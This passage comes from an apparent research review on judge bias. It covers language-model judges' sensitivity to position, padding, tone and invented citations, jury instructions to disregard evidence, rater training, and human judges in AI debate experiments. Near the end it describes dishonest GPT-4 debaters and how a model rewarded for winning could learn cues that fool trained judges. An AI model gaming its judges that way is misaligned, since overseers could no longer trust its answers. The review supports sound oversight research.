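CR is the consistency rate, measured on the same items, and $E$ is the excess. If a cue changes 15% of verdicts and repetition changes 5%, the excess is 10 percentage points. The excess can be slightly too low for an inconsistent judge, because a random change sometimes undoes one the cue caused.

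The correction can change which kind of judge looks steadier. Lukassen and colleagues tested ordinary language models alongside typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. Most typed decision models almost never change a verdict when a judgment is repeated. The median typed decision model looked steadier than the median language-model judge of 2026 in eight of eleven tests by the robustness rate, but in only three by the excess.

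### Judges of 2026

Lukassen and colleagues tested five recent language models (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and the open model Qwen3.8-27B), two older ones and eight typed decision models on CALM's questions. They called a judge biased in a test only if the cue wrongly affected at least 5% of verdicts beyond the effect of repetition, after allowing for sampling error.

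The recent language models showed little position bias, the best-known bias of older models. Swapping the order of two answers changed at most 6% of their verdicts beyond chance, compared with 37% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21% for GPT-4o. But the recent models were at least as sensitive as the older ones to emotional tone and invented citations.

The prompt told every judge to ignore length, but GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded answers that a rewriter had padded, and all five recent models penalized them. The recent models may have overcorrected, or the padding may have made the answers worse to read. The audit can't separate these explanations because it didn't test a prompt without the instruction.

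Another large comparison is more reassuring. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a verbosity bias below 0.011 for all 21 judges it examined on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions. However, it used different judges and material, and one low figure doesn't show how a judge would treat padding added specifically to the better answer. Lukassen and colleagues found the bias in all five recent models only because they had added a test of that kind. CALM pads the worse answer, so a judge that penalizes padding looks robust.

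### Why the cue must appear on both sides

JudgeBiasBench adds its wording and layout cues to the worse answer too. This is a natural way to detect judges that favor a cue, but it ranks judges incorrectly once some have learned to penalize answers that contain the cue.

A small model shows how badly the ranking can go wrong. Suppose that the correct side's arguments are better on average, but not always. As the judge perceives it, the correct side's advantage in quality follows a normal curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the judge picks whichever side seems better. With no cue present, the correct side wins whenever its advantage is above zero. If a cue adds $s$ to that advantage, the judge's accuracy is

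$$P(\text{correct})=\Phi(1+s)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard normal curve that lies below a value. A biased judge gives 0.8 to whichever side uses the cue. With the cue on the wrong side, $s$ is −0.8 and accuracy is $\Phi(0.2)$, or 58%. With the cue on the right side, it is $\Phi(1.8)$, or 96%. A perfect discounter has $s=0$ in both cases and scores $\Phi(1)$, or 84%. An overcorrecting judge takes 0.8 away from the side that uses the cue.

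| Judge | Cue on the wrong side | Cue on the right side | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 58% | 96% | 77% |
| Perfect discounter | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Overcorrecting | 96% | 58% | 77% |

A one-sided test gives only the first column of numbers, where the overcorrecting judge scores highest, 12 points above the judge that does exactly what the developer wanted. The BSR doesn't distinguish these two judges either. Relative to the same pairs without the cue, it is 31% for the biased judge and 0% for both of the others, because neither ever changes a correct verdict when the cue is on the wrong side.

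A crossed test supplies both columns. The gap between them measures the size and direction of the cue's effect. It is 38 points for the biased judge, zero for the discounter and −38 for the overcorrecting judge. The average of the two columns is the judge's accuracy when the cue is equally common on both sides. If a remedy shrinks the gap towards zero, the judge is handling the cue better, but its discrimination has improved only if the average also rises.

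Lukassen and colleagues placed invented citations on each side in turn, and the typed decision models behaved much like the overcorrecting judge. The median model was right 66% of the time without a citation. Its accuracy rose to 81% when the worse answer had the citation and fell to 41% when the better answer had it. A test that placed citations only on the worse answer would have shown a gain of 15 points. The two results average 61%, below the 66% without a citation.

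New studies of remedies still use the one-sided design. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), the tests for citations, confidence and formatting add fabricated references, assertive wording and professional layout only to incorrect answers. The confidence test also phrases the correct answers hesitantly, so a judge that always chose the more hesitant answer would get every item right. The judges that Zhou and colleagues trained on biased examples may likewise have learned to choose the answer without the cue. One of them scored 77.4% with the cue on the worse answer and only 72.1% on the original pairs, though the study's filtering may also have made the rewritten pairs easier.

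A judge may be right to penalize some cues. Lukassen and colleagues point out that their citations were invented and some were implausible, so a judge may have had good reason to distrust them. Only a test with real references could settle this. A crossed test also fixes a cue's likelihood ratio at 1, because the cue appears equally often on both sides. If honest debaters cite more sources than dishonest ones outside the test, a gap of zero is the wrong target, because a judge that rightly gives citations some weight will look biased in the test.

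The measured effect also depends on how closely matched the two sides of each pair are. In the model above, a shift of 0.8 towards the wrong side reduces accuracy by 26 points. If the correct side's average advantage were 3 instead of 1, the same shift would reduce accuracy only from 99.9% to 98.6%. Ye and colleagues suspected something similar in their data, where cues had larger effects on questions whose answers differed less. The typed decision models' probabilities also fit this pattern. Across most of the tests, cues flipped 30% of the verdicts given with less than 60% confidence and 3% of those given with more than 90%. A judge's rate on easy pairs is therefore a poor guide to hard debates, and a drop in BSR after a remedy can mean that the judge has become better at assessing content while the cue still shifts its assessment of the two sides by the same amount.

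### When the rewrite changes more than the cue

All of these tests assume that the rewriter changes only the cue, which is difficult for language models. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4o corrected spelling mistakes almost every time it rewrote a text, whatever it was told to change. If a judge then prefers the rewritten text, the spelling may be the reason.

Their remedy is to rewrite twice. For a text $y$ that has some attribute, let $\mathrm{Re}(y,0)$ be a rewrite without it and $\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)$ a second rewrite that puts it back. If $R$ is a reward model's score, the obvious estimate of the attribute's effect is

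$$R(y)-R(\mathrm{Re}(y,0))$$

and the double-rewrite estimate is

$$R(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1))-R(\mathrm{Re}(y,0))$$

The rewriter corrects the spelling in both texts in the second formula, so the effect of that correction cancels out in the difference.

Reber and colleagues tested the method on an attribute that should not matter, whether a film review begins with a vowel. They added spelling mistakes only to the reviews that did. One of these, beginning with "It", scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with "Great" and tidied the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite gives an estimate that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. When GPT-4o rewrote the review again to begin with "It", the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives an estimated effect of zero. Across the whole collection, the single-rewrite estimate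 moved further from zero as the researchers added more mistakes, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

The choice of method affects conclusions about remedies. Reber and colleagues compared a reward model with a newer one that its developers had designed to reduce several biases, including a preference for length. The newer model looked clearly better when they compared the average scores of long and short answers. The double-rewrite estimate showed a smaller improvement, and indicated that the model may have started to penalise other qualities, such as complexity.

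The method assumes that the rewriter's unintended changes don't depend on whether it is adding or removing the attribute, and that their effect on the score adds to the attribute's effect, with no interaction. Both assumptions could fail for arguments. For example, adding a citation may leave the reasoning intact, but removing one may also delete the claim attached to it. A second rewrite can't restore that claim because it is no longer in the text. Reber and colleagues also acknowledge that there is no objective standard for the quality of a rewrite, so someone still has to read the rewrites.

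Crossed tests can borrow the idea. The experimenter would use the rewriter to make both versions of a debate, one with the cue on the correct side and one with it on the incorrect side, and compare them with each other rather than with the original. General tidying would then affect both versions. JudgeBiasBench gets part of this protection because its rewriter works on both answers in a pair, but it compares the results with the originals, and the worse answer may have needed more tidying.

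The measured effect of emotional tone can depend heavily on how the answers are rewritten. When Lukassen and colleagues gave the better answer an emotional tone, a typical typed decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%, the largest effect in their audit. But both answers in these pairs were factually correct, and the better one was better only in clarity and coherence, which an angry or frightened rewrite could easily reduce. For the language-model judges, differences between the prompts accounted for 90% of the variation in flipped verdicts, with some rewrites flipping almost every judge's verdict and others almost none. Lukassen and colleagues say that only human judgments of the same items could show whether the judges reacted to the tone or to worse answers.

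## Experiments that tell people to disregard presentation

A simple remedy for judges who give too much weight to presentation is to ask them to disregard it. Courts have relied on instructions to disregard for well over a century, and psychologists have tested such instructions on mock jurors since the 1950s. Most of these experiments concern evidence that the law forbids, such as an illegal recording, rather than the tone or length of an argument. A smaller group, on eyewitness testimony, is more relevant to debate because jurors receive a warning that a confident witness may still be wrong.

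### Evidence the jury should not have heard

In a typical experiment, participants read or watch a trial in which someone mentions inadmissible evidence, such as a phone call that the police recorded without permission. The judge then tells one group, chosen at random, to disregard it. A second group gets the evidence without that instruction, and a third gets neither. If the instruction works perfectly, the first group will convict as often as the third.

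*The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 48 such studies with 8,474 participants. On average, the evidence still influenced verdicts after the judge had told jurors to disregard it, an effect Steblay and colleagues called small but robust.

Lawyers often draw a stronger conclusion. Stetson University's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* (2025) reprints part of a brief arguing that an instruction could not undo the harm of jurors hearing a detective on tape tell a suspect "I know that you were right there". The brief quotes the law professor David Sklansky as saying that such instructions "do not work". But in the quoted article, *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other* (2013), Sklansky was describing the conventional view in order to reject it. He thought the instructions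 probably do work, though imperfectly.

Sklansky listed 33 published experiments, and their results vary widely. In an early one, jurors awarded more damages after the judge told them to disregard a driver's insurance. In a London experiment from 1973, jurors were more willing to convict when they learned of a similar past conviction, and an instruction to disregard it removed the whole effect. Later authors often reported the London result as mixed or negative. In a 1998 experiment, news coverage before the trial did not raise the conviction rate, but coverage followed by a warning slightly lowered it, perhaps because jurors corrected for a bias they didn't have.

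Some of the pessimism comes from how researchers designed the experiments. Suppose 40% of jurors convict without hearing the forbidden evidence, 60% convict after hearing it, and 45% convict after hearing it and being told to disregard it. The instruction has removed three quarters of the effect. But several studies left out the group that heard the evidence without an instruction. With only the 45% and 40% figures to compare, researchers might conclude that the instruction had failed. Sklansky compared this to testing a drug by checking whether patients end up as healthy as people who were never ill.

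He also found instructions that would not have helped even if jurors had obeyed them. In one bank robbery case, the judge told jurors to use an earlier conviction only to help decide who had committed the robbery. That was the question at issue, so an obedient juror could still have reasoned that a man with a record was more likely to be the robber.

### Why a reason can help

According to Steblay and colleagues, instructions worked better when the judge said that the evidence was unreliable, hearsay or irrelevant than when the judge gave no reason or said that the police had obtained it illegally. In an experiment by Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers, jurors disregarded a wiretap when the judge called it unreliable, but did so less consistently when the judge called it illegal. An illegal recording of a confession may still be accurate, so jurors who care about reaching the right verdict have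 a reason to use it.

*Intentionally biased* provides more direct evidence that willingness matters. In two of its four studies, most participants said they wanted to use the information they were supposed to ignore. In a third, the information affected only those who wanted to use it. In the fourth, persuading mock jurors to ignore inadmissible evidence reduced its impact. These results suggest that some people who seem unable to ignore information actually disagree with the instruction to ignore it.

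A debate judge who is told only to "ignore the citations" may reasonably decline if they believe that careful people cite their sources. Telling the judge that "either debater can invent a citation, and you have no way to look it up" explains why a citation is weak evidence. If that explanation isn't true of the debates in question, judges who accept it will discard something useful.

Giving a reason doesn't always help, however. In another experiment on Sklansky's list, jurors disregarded a past conviction when the judge simply told them to, but not when the judge also explained the legal basis. *Jurors' Responses to Unusual Inadmissible Evidence* (Pickel, Karam and Warner, 2009) found that mock jurors could ignore a neutral piece of evidence but not an unusual one. If the same is true of arguments, a striking phrase will be harder to discount than a few extra paragraphs.

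*Who is Afraid of the Pink Elephant?* (Engel, Golder and Rahal, 2024) used online experiments with 1,432 Americans to compare four ways of getting people to disregard evidence. One was a plain instruction to ignore it. Another acknowledged that this was difficult and encouraged people to neutralise the evidence's influence, and a third stressed that using it would make the trial unfair. The last offered a bonus for reaching the same verdict as most people who had never heard the evidence. This is a strong test of motivation because it pays people to work out what they would have thought without the evidence. The interventions reduced but did not eliminate the influence of a wiretap.

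Engel and colleagues had started with past convictions, which they expected to bias people strongly. But in repeated attempts, telling people about a past conviction never made them significantly more likely to find the defendant guilty. The researchers added the wiretap for comparison only after these attempts. A remedy can't remove a bias that the material doesn't produce, and the same problem affects one of the more hopeful recent results.

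Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2024), in *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, tried four additions to the standard instruction in a case about a shooting in a bar. The additions had jurors promise at the start to disregard inadmissible evidence, give advice for future jurors, hear the judge explain that the defendant's past conviction was too old to be relevant, and read a defence lawyer's suggestion that the prosecution had raised it because its case was weak. In the first study, with 322 participants, none of the additions had a significant effect alone. The estimated chance of a not-guilty vote was 60% with all four additions and 48% with none.

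The second study had 624 participants and included a group that never heard about the past conviction. The odds of a guilty verdict were 1.47 times as high among jurors who received only the standard instruction as among those who received all four additions. This difference was significant only in a one-tailed test (p = 0.049), which counts an effect in only one direction. A two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.10. The past conviction had no detectable effect on verdicts, and jurors who received the four additions convicted less often than those who never heard about it. The additions may therefore have made jurors more reluctant to convict without helping them disregard it.

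### Warnings about eyewitnesses

Juries find eyewitnesses persuasive, but a witness who picks the wrong man may be sincere and certain. Since 2012, judges in New Jersey have had a long jury instruction on eyewitness identification. It explains how memory works and lists things to consider, such as the lighting, the witness's stress and how the police ran the line-up. It also warns that a witness's confidence may not, by itself, show that an identification is reliable.

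*The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity* (Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson, 2015) tested that instruction on 335 people recruited online. They watched a 30-to-40-minute video of a murder trial in which the prosecution relied on one eyewitness. In the version with strong identification evidence, the officer running the line-up didn't know which of the eight photographs showed the suspect and told the witness that the culprit might not be among them. In the weak version, the officer knew, gave no such warning, used only five photographs and confirmed the witness's choice afterwards. The judge then read either the New Jersey instruction or a much shorter one used in Florida.

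With the Florida instruction, 23% of jurors convicted after the weak identification and 26% after the strong one. With the New Jersey instruction, the figures were 9% and 12%. The odds of a guilty verdict were about two and a half times as high under the Florida instruction, but the gap between the weak and strong identifications was three percentage points under both. In signal detection terms, jurors given the New Jersey instruction were more sceptical overall but no better at distinguishing weak identifications from strong ones.

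Papailiou and colleagues also summarised experiments on two other ways of warning jurors. In the Telfaire instruction, common since the 1970s, the judge asks jurors to consider whether the witness had a good opportunity to see the offender. The I-I-Eye aid, tested on 293 students, is a set of 24 slides about what makes identifications reliable. The table adds $d'$, calculated here from the published conviction rates by counting a conviction after a strong identification as a hit and one after a weak identification as a false alarm.

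| Experiment | What jurors received | Convict, weak identification | Convict, strong identification | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papailiou and colleagues | Florida instruction | 23% | 26% | 0.10 |
| Papailiou and colleagues | New Jersey instruction | 9% | 12% | 0.17 |
| Telfaire experiment | No Telfaire instruction | 3% | 41% | 1.65 |
| Telfaire experiment | Telfaire instruction | 3% | 7% | 0.41 |
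| I-I-Eye experiment | Standard instructions | about 30% | about 30% | about 0 |
| I-I-Eye experiment | Slides | 16% | 55% | 1.12 |

The Telfaire instruction did the most damage. Jurors already distrusted the weak identification, so the warning had almost nothing to correct and mainly led them to reject the strong one. The $d'$ values are rough because of the 3% conviction rates, but a fall from 41% to 7% is large. A later experiment on the Telfaire instruction found no general scepticism and no improvement in discrimination.

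Jurors who saw the slides convicted less often after the weak identification and more often after the strong one. A higher bar for conviction could not produce both changes. The students in that experiment read a short written case, so the effect might be smaller in a full trial.

The New Jersey experiment is weaker evidence than its title suggests. With 80 to 88 people in each group, it could easily have missed a change of up to about 16 percentage points in the gap between weak and strong identifications, though probably not one as large as the slides produced. Jurors given the Florida instruction also barely distinguished the two identifications, so the New Jersey instruction failed to give jurors a skill they lacked to begin with. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of the sentence about confidence, because the two versions of the trial differed in how the police had behaved,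 not in how certain the witness sounded.

Other studies of the same instruction, often called the Henderson instruction after the court case behind it, had similar results with one exception. In *Henderson Instructions*, 468 people watched a simulated trial. Again, the instruction made them more sceptical of the identification overall instead of more sensitive to its quality. In the first of two studies in *Eyewitness Identification Jury Instructions*, giving jurors only the parts relevant to the case was less effective than intended. In the second, jurors were most sensitive to the quality of the identification when they heard about every factor and also evaluated the evidence before giving a verdict. The evaluation step may have mattered as much as the wording.

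Papailiou and colleagues suggest several reasons why jurors became more sceptical without becoming more discerning. Jurors learned that high stress impairs memory, for example, but not how much stress counts as high, so a juror in doubt may assume that the problem applies. The instruction also took about 15 minutes to read, compared with 5 for the Florida version, and jurors may have wondered why the judge would spend so long on the unreliability of eyewitnesses if this one could be trusted. The slides, by contrast, were shown before the case and seemed to come from the researchers, so students had less reason to read them as a hint about the verdict.

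The jurors thought they understood the judge's instructions well, rating their understanding at about 5.5 on a six-point scale, whichever instruction they had heard. Asking debate judges whether they understood or followed a warning would therefore be a poor substitute for checking their verdicts.

### Directing attention to the evidence that counts

An instruction can also tell people what to look at. For *A contest study to reduce attractiveness-based discrimination in social judgment*, Roy, Jaeger and colleagues (2024) invited researchers to submit ways of reducing favouritism towards good-looking people, and tested 30 of them on more than 20,000 participants. The participants decided whether to admit applicants to an imaginary honour society. Each application contained two grade averages, an interview score, a rating for a recommendation letter and a photograph. Half of the applicants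 were better qualified than the rest, so each decision had a correct answer. Both groups included attractive and unattractive people, so the study, unlike the trial experiments, was a crossed test with an answer key.

Roy and colleagues separately measured $d'$, participants' ability to tell stronger applicants from weaker ones, and the difference between the standards they applied to attractive and unattractive applicants. Two of the 30 interventions improved both measures, one improved only the first, and another improved only the second. All four had similar effects when the irrelevant information was an applicant's politics, and among people who said they had hiring experience.

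The contest rules barred any mention of attractiveness, so none of the interventions was a bias-aware instruction. The most effective ones mostly gave people a concrete strategy for concentrating on the qualifications. But only four of the 30 interventions succeeded, and some very similar ones had different effects, so an instruction that sounds sensible may not work.

Explicit instructions to ignore a feature can work in a simple task. Roy and colleagues cite an experiment in which students saw a Black or a White man and had to identify quickly whether he was holding a gun or a harmless object. Rehearsing a rule such as "If I see a person, then I will ignore his race!" reduced racial bias. The students could easily separate the man's race from the object in his hand. A debate judge has a harder task, because the same sentence conveys both the debater's confidence and the claim.

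### From one witness to two debaters

Discounting presentation may be harder in one way than disregarding inadmissible evidence. A juror can disregard a wiretap and still consider the rest of the evidence, and a debate judge can do something similar with a citation at the end of a sentence, but the judge can't remove the tone of an argument and read what is left. Discounting presentation may be easier in another way, because the wiretap might contain a genuine confession, which is useful information the juror has to give up, while a judge who understands that an invented reference is worthless loses no information by ignoring it.

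Mock trials also measure something different from debate experiments. The trials usually have no true culprit, and experimenters judge an instruction to disregard evidence by whether it brings the conviction rate back to that of jurors who never heard the evidence. An instruction could remove the evidence's influence by this measure and still leave jurors no better at telling guilty defendants from innocent ones. The eyewitness experiments also vary the quality of the identification, but a witness can be mistaken after a good line-up or correct after a bad one.

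Another difference is that jurors must acquit if they have a reasonable doubt, so a warning that creates doubt changes verdicts even if they learn nothing from it. Consultancy has the same problem because the judge hears from only one adviser, but in a debate the doubt would apply to both sides and mostly cancel out.

A warning that makes a judge equally sceptical of both debaters can still change the verdict. Suppose a judge leans towards the wrong answer by 1 point before reading anything, and the honest debater's argument is better by 1.5 points, so the honest side wins by half a point. If a warning leads the judge to give half as much weight to both debaters' arguments, the honest side's advantage shrinks to 0.75 points, and the judge's original lean is enough to make the wrong answer win. Something like this may explain the Telfaire result, since jurors stopped giving much weight even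 to a strong identification. Experimenters who warn debate judges should therefore also record what the judges believed beforehand, to check whether the warning made them rely more on those beliefs.

Who gives the warning may also matter. Papailiou and colleagues describe an earlier study of expert witnesses who testified about the weaknesses of eyewitness evidence. When the experts appeared for opposing sides, jurors became better at distinguishing strong identifications from weak ones. When the court appointed the expert, jurors became sceptical of both. One explanation is that people examine a partisan's claims more closely and tend to accept a neutral authority's at face value. In a debate, the opponent can give the partisan warning by pointing out that a confident claim has no support. But a dishonest opponent can say the same about a confident claim that is true, so the judge still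 has to check who is right.

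## Training human judges with practice and feedback

A judge who is told to ignore citations still has to work out how. Training can give the judge practice cases, with the right answer and an explanation of any mistakes after each one. Much of the research on this training comes from the workplace, where managers rate staff on several qualities at once and an employee's charm can raise their ratings on unrelated qualities. Two of the best-known experiments on AI debate also trained their human judges, but they did so to test the debate protocol fairly, not to find out whether the training worked.

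### Teaching raters to avoid errors

Psychologists call it a halo error when one good impression raises every mark a person receives, and a leniency error when a rater marks everyone too generously. Rater-error training teaches people about these errors and how to avoid them. The equivalent for a debate judge would be a lesson on how length, confidence and citations sway people.

Training can remove the signs of halo from a rater's marks and still make them less accurate. Suppose an employee deserves 7 out of 10 for courtesy, 3 for accuracy and 6 for punctuality. A rater charmed by the courtesy gives 7, 6 and 7, a total error of 4 points. After training, he knows that marks this close together look like halo, so he spreads them out and gives 7, 6 and 3. The total error rises to 6 points, even though the marks now cover the same range as the deserved ones and a measure of halo based on their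 spread would detect no halo.

An experimenter can notice this only by knowing what marks the employee deserved. *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* (1979) used short videotapes of actors performing two jobs. Their scripts depicted realistic levels of skill on each quality, which gave the researchers a standard to compare the ratings with. Without a standard, researchers can only look for suspicious patterns, such as high marks on every quality, and these may be accurate because some employees really are good at everything. *Rating the Ratings* (Saal, Downey and Lahey, 1980) reviewed more than 20 articles published from 1975 to 1977 and found that researchers defined and measured rating errors inconsistently.

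In a 1980 experiment by John Bernardin and Earl Pence, error training taught raters to give lower marks, and marks that varied more from one quality to the next, without making their ratings more accurate. Bernardin and Pence subtitled the study "Creating New Response Sets and Decreasing Accuracy", where a response set is a habit of answering in a certain pattern whatever the case. A year later, Bernardin and Ronald Buckley suggested that participants in such studies may also pick up on what the experimenter hopes to see, because error training makes its purpose obvious. Jurors who heard New Jersey's eyewitness instruction likewise became more sceptical without becoming more discerning.

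In *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, Pulakos (1983) randomly assigned 108 raters to compare error training with training aimed directly at accuracy. Error training reduced halo but not inaccuracy. Accuracy training made ratings more accurate, and combining the two did worse than accuracy training alone. If debate judges respond the same way, adding warnings about polished prose to an otherwise good course could make it less effective. *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats* similarly reported that error training in earlier work reduced common errors but had "virtually no effect on rating accuracy".

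Lack of effort is probably not the main problem. In his thesis, Robert Heneman compared error training, observation training and a control group, and the results supported none of his hypotheses. He tentatively concluded that raters already want to be accurate and that training should build skill rather than motivation.

### Teaching raters a shared standard

Bernardin and Buckley proposed frame-of-reference training in 1981 as an alternative to error training. It aims to get all raters to apply the same standard. The trainer explains each quality being rated and describes good, average and poor performance. Raters then mark practice cases, compare their marks with agreed scores, and hear the reasons for any gap.

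A session for debate judges could use the two arguments about the coat. The trainees score both, and the trainer then explains that the polished argument gets no credit in the agreed score for citing Hartwell, because either debater could have made up a citation. In the next practice case, the correct side should have the citation. Otherwise the trainees may learn to mark down any argument with a citation, which would be another response set.

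Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater training for performance appraisal*, combined the results of earlier studies of four kinds of training, including error training and frame-of-reference training. They analyzed halo, leniency, rating accuracy and observation accuracy separately, so a reduction in halo was not counted as an improvement in accuracy. Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, updated the analysis with more than four times as many studies and concluded that frame-of-reference training makes ratings more accurate. Woehr (1994), in *Understanding Frame-of-Reference Training*, found the same in an experiment with 174 participants.

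*Beyond rating accuracy* (2024), a more recent analysis of four studies, found that frame-of-reference training helped most with recognising poor performance, and that the setting made little difference. Judges who got better at recognising poor arguments would be valuable in debate, provided they didn't also start marking down good ones.

These results don't show which part of the training makes it effective. McCusker and Hauenstein (2017), in *Rater training*, argued that earlier studies had lacked rigorous control groups, which made it easy for frame-of-reference training to look effective. They separated the training's content from the practice and feedback, and used a more carefully designed control group. Repeated practice made ratings more accurate, and feedback on the practice improved accuracy further. The content brought raters into closer agreement but made them no more accurate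 than the control group.

The difference between agreement and accuracy matters for debate because agreement is much easier to measure. If ten judges have all learned to treat a list of references as a sign of care, they will agree about the polished argument and all be wrong about the coat.

### Scoring a judge's confidence

A debate judge can practise stating how sure they are as well as choosing a side. For calibration feedback, the judge gives a probability for each answer, learns which answer was correct and receives a score. Irving and Askell modelled their "superjudges" on forecasters, who get this kind of feedback whenever an event they made a prediction about does or doesn't happen.

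Two common scores depend only on $p$, the probability that the judge gave to the answer that turned out to be correct:

$$\text{Brier score}=(1-p)^2\qquad\qquad\text{log score}=\log_2 p$$

Brier scores range from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). The best log score is also 0, and worse scores are negative, with no lower limit.

Suppose a judge has read the two arguments about the coat and thinks there is a 70% chance that the plain one is right. If the judge says 70%, the Brier score will be 0.09 if the plain argument is right (0.3 squared) and 0.49 if it is wrong (0.7 squared). The judge can expect an average of

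$$0.7\times0.09+0.3\times0.49=0.21$$

The table compares this honest report with two others the same judge might give.

| Probability the judge reports | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | −1.00 |
| 70% (honest) | 0.21 | −0.88 |
| 95% | 0.27 | −1.35 |

Both rules are "strictly proper", meaning that an honest report has the best expected score. Exaggerating to 95% has a worse expected score than admitting to having no idea. The penalty is especially large under the log score, where a judge who says 95% and is wrong scores −4.3.

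A good score requires both discrimination and calibration, and a judge can have one without the other. If the correct answer is equally likely to be on either side, a judge who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which answer is correct. In Michael and colleagues' debates between copies of GPT-4, the judges' running estimates were better calibrated than in any other condition, apparently because so many estimates lay between 50% and 60%.

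Better calibration alone doesn't change which side wins. Suppose polish leads a judge to assign 90% probability to a wrong answer, and feedback then teaches the judge to say 70% whenever they feel 90% sure. The judge's scores will improve, but the wrong answer will still win. As with general scepticism, the adjustment applies to both sides and cancels out when the judge chooses.

It can still reduce what a debater gains from polish if developers reward debaters according to the judge's probability instead of the verdict alone. Michael and colleagues scored each debater by the log of the probability that the judge finally gave to that debater's answer. Under that rule, the dishonest debater in the example would score −0.51 instead of −0.15, and the honest debater would lose less, scoring −1.74 instead of −3.32.

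### Student debaters as judges

The 19 participants in Michael and colleagues' experiment, who took turns as debaters and judges, were far from typical lay judges. Twelve were members of New York University's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student with six years of training in Jewish legal reasoning.

The judge gave a probability for each answer before reading any arguments and again after every round, then chose whether to stop or pay for another round. The final score was

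$$S=\log_2 p-0.05t$$

where $t$ is the number of times the judge had asked to continue. A judge who bought two extra rounds and finished with 90% on the correct answer would score −0.15 − 0.10, or −0.25. The screen showed what the judge would score if either answer turned out to be right. A leaderboard ranked judges by their average, although their hourly pay didn't depend on it.

After each debate, the judge saw the correct answer and filled in a form with questions including why the verdict had been right or wrong. The group also met regularly to review debates that had gone badly, much as a frame-of-reference trainer reviews practice ratings. Every judge got this feedback because Michael and colleagues wanted the judges to be as effective as possible.

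The judges averaged −0.89 in debates between people and −1.24 in consultancies with a human consultant. A judge who said 50% at the start and stopped would have scored −1, which is better than the consultancy judges' average, even though they were right 74% of the time. The penalty for extra rounds explains only part of this. A judge who is right 74% of the time and always says 74% averages −0.83 before the penalty, and the average consultancy's four rounds would lower that to about −1. The rest of the shortfall comes from the mismatch between the judges' stated confidence and how often they were right.

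Michael and colleagues measured calibration by sorting final verdicts into confidence bands of ten percentage points and comparing confidence with accuracy in each band. The average gap was 0.11 for debates and 0.17 for consultancies. Debate judges were still overconfident at the top of the scale despite regular feedback. When they were at least 95% sure, they were right 88% of the time.

In the group sessions, judges learned from feedback not to believe debaters just because they engage with the judge's questions. That warning about manner would apply to almost any debater, but other lessons concerned GPT-4's particular weaknesses. Judges advised one another to be suspicious when it offered few quotations, and to ask it for a summary of the whole story, which might give away the correct answer. They were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, but only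 74% when it argued for the right one. Dishonest human consultants deceived them in 40% of cases.

Tips like these work only while debaters keep the habits they had in the practice cases, because feedback teaches a judge how much more common each cue was in correct arguments than in incorrect ones in those cases. If developers reward a model for winning, it can learn to supply more quotations and keep its summaries consistent. A judge who has learned to trust well-quoted arguments will then be easier to fool than a beginner.

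### Crowdworkers as judges

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) also used questions about science-fiction stories that the judges had not read, but its debaters were copies of GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time. The researchers recruited 30 fluent English speakers as judges through an annotation company and paid them $35 an hour. The judges spent a week answering 24 practice questions, divided equally between two forms of debate and two of consultancy, and saw the correct answer after each question.

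These questions were easier than the ones in the main experiment and came from magazine articles instead of fiction. Khan and colleagues chose them because a method for supervising advanced AI will have to carry over from easy questions with known answers to hard ones whose answers aren't known. For the same reason, they didn't show judges the correct answers after the practice week or use accuracy to select judges. After a second week, on hard questions, they removed the judges who agreed least with the group and those who wrote poor explanations, which left 21. They later found that ranking the judges by accuracy gave nearly the same order as ranking them by agreement, though this may not hold for debates in which most judges fall for the same cue.

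Calibration training caused more trouble because many judges, who saw a quadratic score similar to the Brier score during practice, decided that the best strategy was always to give the highest possible confidence. That strategy is only slightly worse than reporting accurate confidence. A judge who is right in 88% of debates and always says 95%, the maximum the experiment allowed, has an average Brier score of 0.111. Always saying 88% improves it only to 0.106, a difference that would be hard to notice after 24 questions. Khan and colleagues removed the score, told the judges to aim for good calibration, and had them spend one to two hours on a calibration game from the forecasting site Metaculus.

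In the main experiment, the judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. Asking the debaters questions between rounds made no difference to the judges' accuracy. Their Brier scores were also better in debates than in consultancies. They tended to be underconfident, whereas the student debaters had been overconfident at the top of the scale. The judges' more confident verdicts were more often right. In debates without questions from the judge, they were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were right.

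| | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 19 people, mostly experienced debaters, who also argued | 21 crowdworkers selected from 30 |
| Feedback on correct answers | After every case, plus group sessions | After 24 easy practice questions only |
| Calibration training | Log score and leaderboard | Quadratic score, later replaced by a calibration game |
| Accuracy in debate | 84% (human debaters) | 88% (GPT-4 Turbo) |
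| Accuracy in consultancy | 74% (human consultants) | 78% (GPT-4 Turbo) |
| Untrained group of judges | None | None |

### What the debate experiments leave open

Neither experiment randomly assigned judges to training or no training, so it's unclear how much of the 84% or 88% accuracy is due to training. Khan and colleagues also dropped nine of their 30 recruits, which may have raised accuracy by itself. Their judges' accuracy in debates without questions stayed between 86% and 92% over roughly two months of trials, but they kept changing the debaters and the instructions, so these figures don't show whether the judges improved with practice.

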